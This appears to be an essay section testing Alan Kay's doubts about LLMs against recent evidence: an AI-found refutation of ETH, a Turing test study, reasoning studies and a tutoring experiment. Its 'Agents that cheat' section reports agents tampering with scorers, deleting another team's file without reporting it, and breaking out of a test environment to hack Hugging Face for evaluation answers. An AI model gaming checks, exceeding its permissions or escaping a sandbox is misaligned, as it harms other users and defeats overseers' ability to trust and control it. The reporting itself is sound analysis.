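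According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and check the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before publication. The original text was correct despite being badly written, whereas the usual worry about LLMs is that their text reads well but is wrong.

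A plausible mistake could still get past a proof checker, but only in the statement being proved. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Szeider checked this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result. He also found that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The discovery therefore changes what is known about 3-SAT but doesn't help anyone solve a real instance of it.

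Critics can reply that a correct result shows competence, not understanding. One version of this reply credits the proof checker, because a program that sent random strings to Lean would eventually prove everything provable without understanding any of it. But random search is far too slow to explain such results. With 100 possible symbols, there are $100^{1000} = 10^{2000}$ strings of 1,000 symbols, so a program that finds a proof in any practical amount of time must be very good at choosing which strings to try.

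Another version of the claim is that someone who understands a proof should be able to explain it, and the first draft clearly failed that test. Other authors explained the proof better within days. Fortnow recommends starting with an exposition by Ryan O'Donnell, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation. The criticism of the draft is fair, but human mathematicians also write proofs that their colleagues can't read, and people don't usually conclude that those mathematicians didn't understand the theorem.

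The refutation is hard to explain unless the AI has some understanding of at least this part of mathematics, in the sense of a working model it can apply to new cases. The proof is not evidence for or against a conscious experience of understanding. According to an attendee's summary, Kay called the technology behind chatbots "fundamentally not intelligent" in his Royal Society talk, a year before the refutation. To defend that description now, he would need a definition of "intelligent" that excludes settling a 27-year-old question in complexity theory.

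### Agents that cheat

Few tasks can be checked as strictly as a proof in Lean. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

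InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

An agent that games its scorer may still understand the task. Tampering with a scorer usually takes a fairly accurate idea of how it works, and an agent might know perfectly well what the user wanted but pursue the score because its training rewarded that. Lack of understanding may explain the deleted file, but it seems like a poor explanation for a July 2026 incident that InternetUA also recalls, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

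Cheating rates are good evidence about whether a model can be trusted, but weak evidence about whether it understands. When a grader can be fooled, a high score may only show that the output looked correct. How much this matters depends on the model, since some rarely cheat and others do so in more than half of their runs.

### Telling people and programs apart

The claim that people are easily fooled is easier to test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program simultaneously for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Some of the LLMs received only basic instructions and background information, while others also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old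 who uses slang and doesn't pretend to know much. The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
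| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator guessing at random would judge the program to be the human half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona was chosen more often than that, so it seemed more human than the humans did. Neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent use of chatbots consistently affected accuracy across the two groups.

Gullibility explains only part of this result, so it supports Kay less strongly than it first appears to. The same interrogators who mistook GPT-4.5 for a human usually recognized ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, as a machine, so the program made a large difference. Gullibility doesn't fully explain ELIZA's 23% either. Many of the people who chose ELIZA did so because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from a modern chatbot.

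But the persona doubled the rate at which GPT-4.5 was judged human, from 36% to 73%, without making the model any more capable. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so a program could do well by imitating a bored teenager's small talk. Interrogators were more accurate when they said something strange or tried a standard trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions, but they did this much less often.

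*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) replies to critics of the test, including those at the Royal Society meeting that Kay helped to organise. Gonçalves argues that the complaint about gullibility applies to Weizenbaum's version of the test, not Turing's. Weizenbaum wanted to build a simple program that would appear intelligent, whereas Turing wanted a machine that had learned enough to hold its own. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a structure planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating".

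Turing also knew that people see minds where there may be none. He wrote in 1948 that playing chess against a machine feels like facing something alive, and that how intelligent a thing seems depends partly on the observer's state of mind and training. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as judges. Experts can be biased the other way, because they tend to stop calling what a machine does intelligent once they can explain how it does it.

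This defends Turing well, but it casts doubt on the 2025 result. Gonçalves holds that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, and the persona prompt looks a lot like such engineering. Jones and Bergen reply that it makes no real difference whether the behaviour comes from the model or from the prompt's writers, because developers could train a model to behave that way by default. They are right about the risk of impersonation, but the 36% is probably the more informative number for judging intelligence, and it falls short of a clear pass.

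The test also measures a different kind of fooling from the one that worried Kay. The interrogators were trying to spot a machine, while most chatbot users already know they are talking to one, and the danger is that they trust it too much. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes how someone who accepts an AI-written answer at the top of a search page has in effect treated it as equal to a knowledgeable person's reply, without meaning to judge anything. Rapaport thinks passing a Turing test is irrelevant to the social and moral issues this raises, which is close to Kay's view that people should worry about human blindness.

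### Fast and slow thinking in machines

Kahneman's labels were easy to apply to the LLMs of 2023. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) describes a study in which Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave ten generations of OpenAI's models problems designed to trick human intuition. In one of them, the lilies on a lake double every day and cover it after 10 days, and the question is when they covered half of it. Many people think of 5 days, but the answer is 9 because the lilies double on the last day.

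Fewer than 40% of people solved problems of this type. GPT-3 solved under 5% and gave the intuitive wrong answer about 80% of the time. When the prompt included a line such as "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", GPT-3 always worked step by step, its accuracy rose to about 30%, and its intuitive errors fell to about 25%. GPT-4 solved nearly 80% when it wrote out its steps.

Writing out its working helps an LLM because the model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do only a little before an immediate answer. If it writes 200 tokens of working first, it gets 200 more rounds of computation, and each round can use the results of earlier ones. In this limited sense, the comparison with slow thinking is a good one.

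But the study also found that ChatGPT did better than people even when the researchers prevented it from writing out steps. Kosinski took this to mean that the models' intuitions may be better than ours. A more ordinary explanation is that such puzzles are common in textbooks and online, and a model that has seen many of them may recognise the trick. Kosinski also asked why people call the same behaviour understanding in a human and something else in a model. His paper states more cautiously that AI typically works in fundamentally different ways even when its output looks human.

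In 2023 users had to ask an LLM to write out its intermediate steps. Developers have since built reasoning models, LLMs trained to do this before they answer, so describing LLMs as purely fast thinkers is out of date. On 20 May 2026, six days before Kay's answer about the "AI command line", OpenAI announced that an internal reasoning model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had put the problem on a list of top Erdős problems in April, partly to correct the impression that AI had been solving only trivial ones.

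The comparison with human slow thinking now fails on a different point, stamina. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AIs can keep going for longer than mathematicians, in more treacherous waters, "without getting overwhelmed". A model may still stop early, though not from tiredness. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most of the prompt behind one successful OpenAI proof was meant to get the LLM to "actually put in the effort". That prompt had the model divide its work among as many as 64 agents.

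None of this makes the user think more slowly. Kay's 2016 advice and his Royal Society talk both suggest that his point is about the user. If so, better reasoning by the machine doesn't answer it.

### Students with and without help

The best test of the danger to learners is a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics problems in three groups. One group had only the usual course materials, another could also use a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and the third could also use a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers. The tutor's instructions included the correct solutions and advice from teachers. All the students then took an exam without any help.

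During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% better than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% better. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group did 17% worse than students who had practiced without AI, and the tutor group did about as well as them. Students in the plain-chatbot group didn't think they had learned less.

That last result fits Kay's old worry about adaptation, that people fail to notice what they lose by using a medium. The experiment measured this loss, at least over the short term. It also suggests that the harm came from how students used the chatbot, since many just asked it for the answer. A more accurate model wouldn't fix this and might make copying more tempting.

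A few changes to the instructions removed most of the harm but didn't produce much extra learning, since the tutor group's huge advantage in practice almost disappeared in the exam. Defenders of AI tutoring can fairly point out that the GPT-4 of 2023 was far weaker than current models. The experiment covered only a small part of one school's mathematics course and tested students soon after they practised, so it doesn't show what a year with a good tutor would do. It also didn't have the children build something themselves, which Kay has recommended since the Dynabook.
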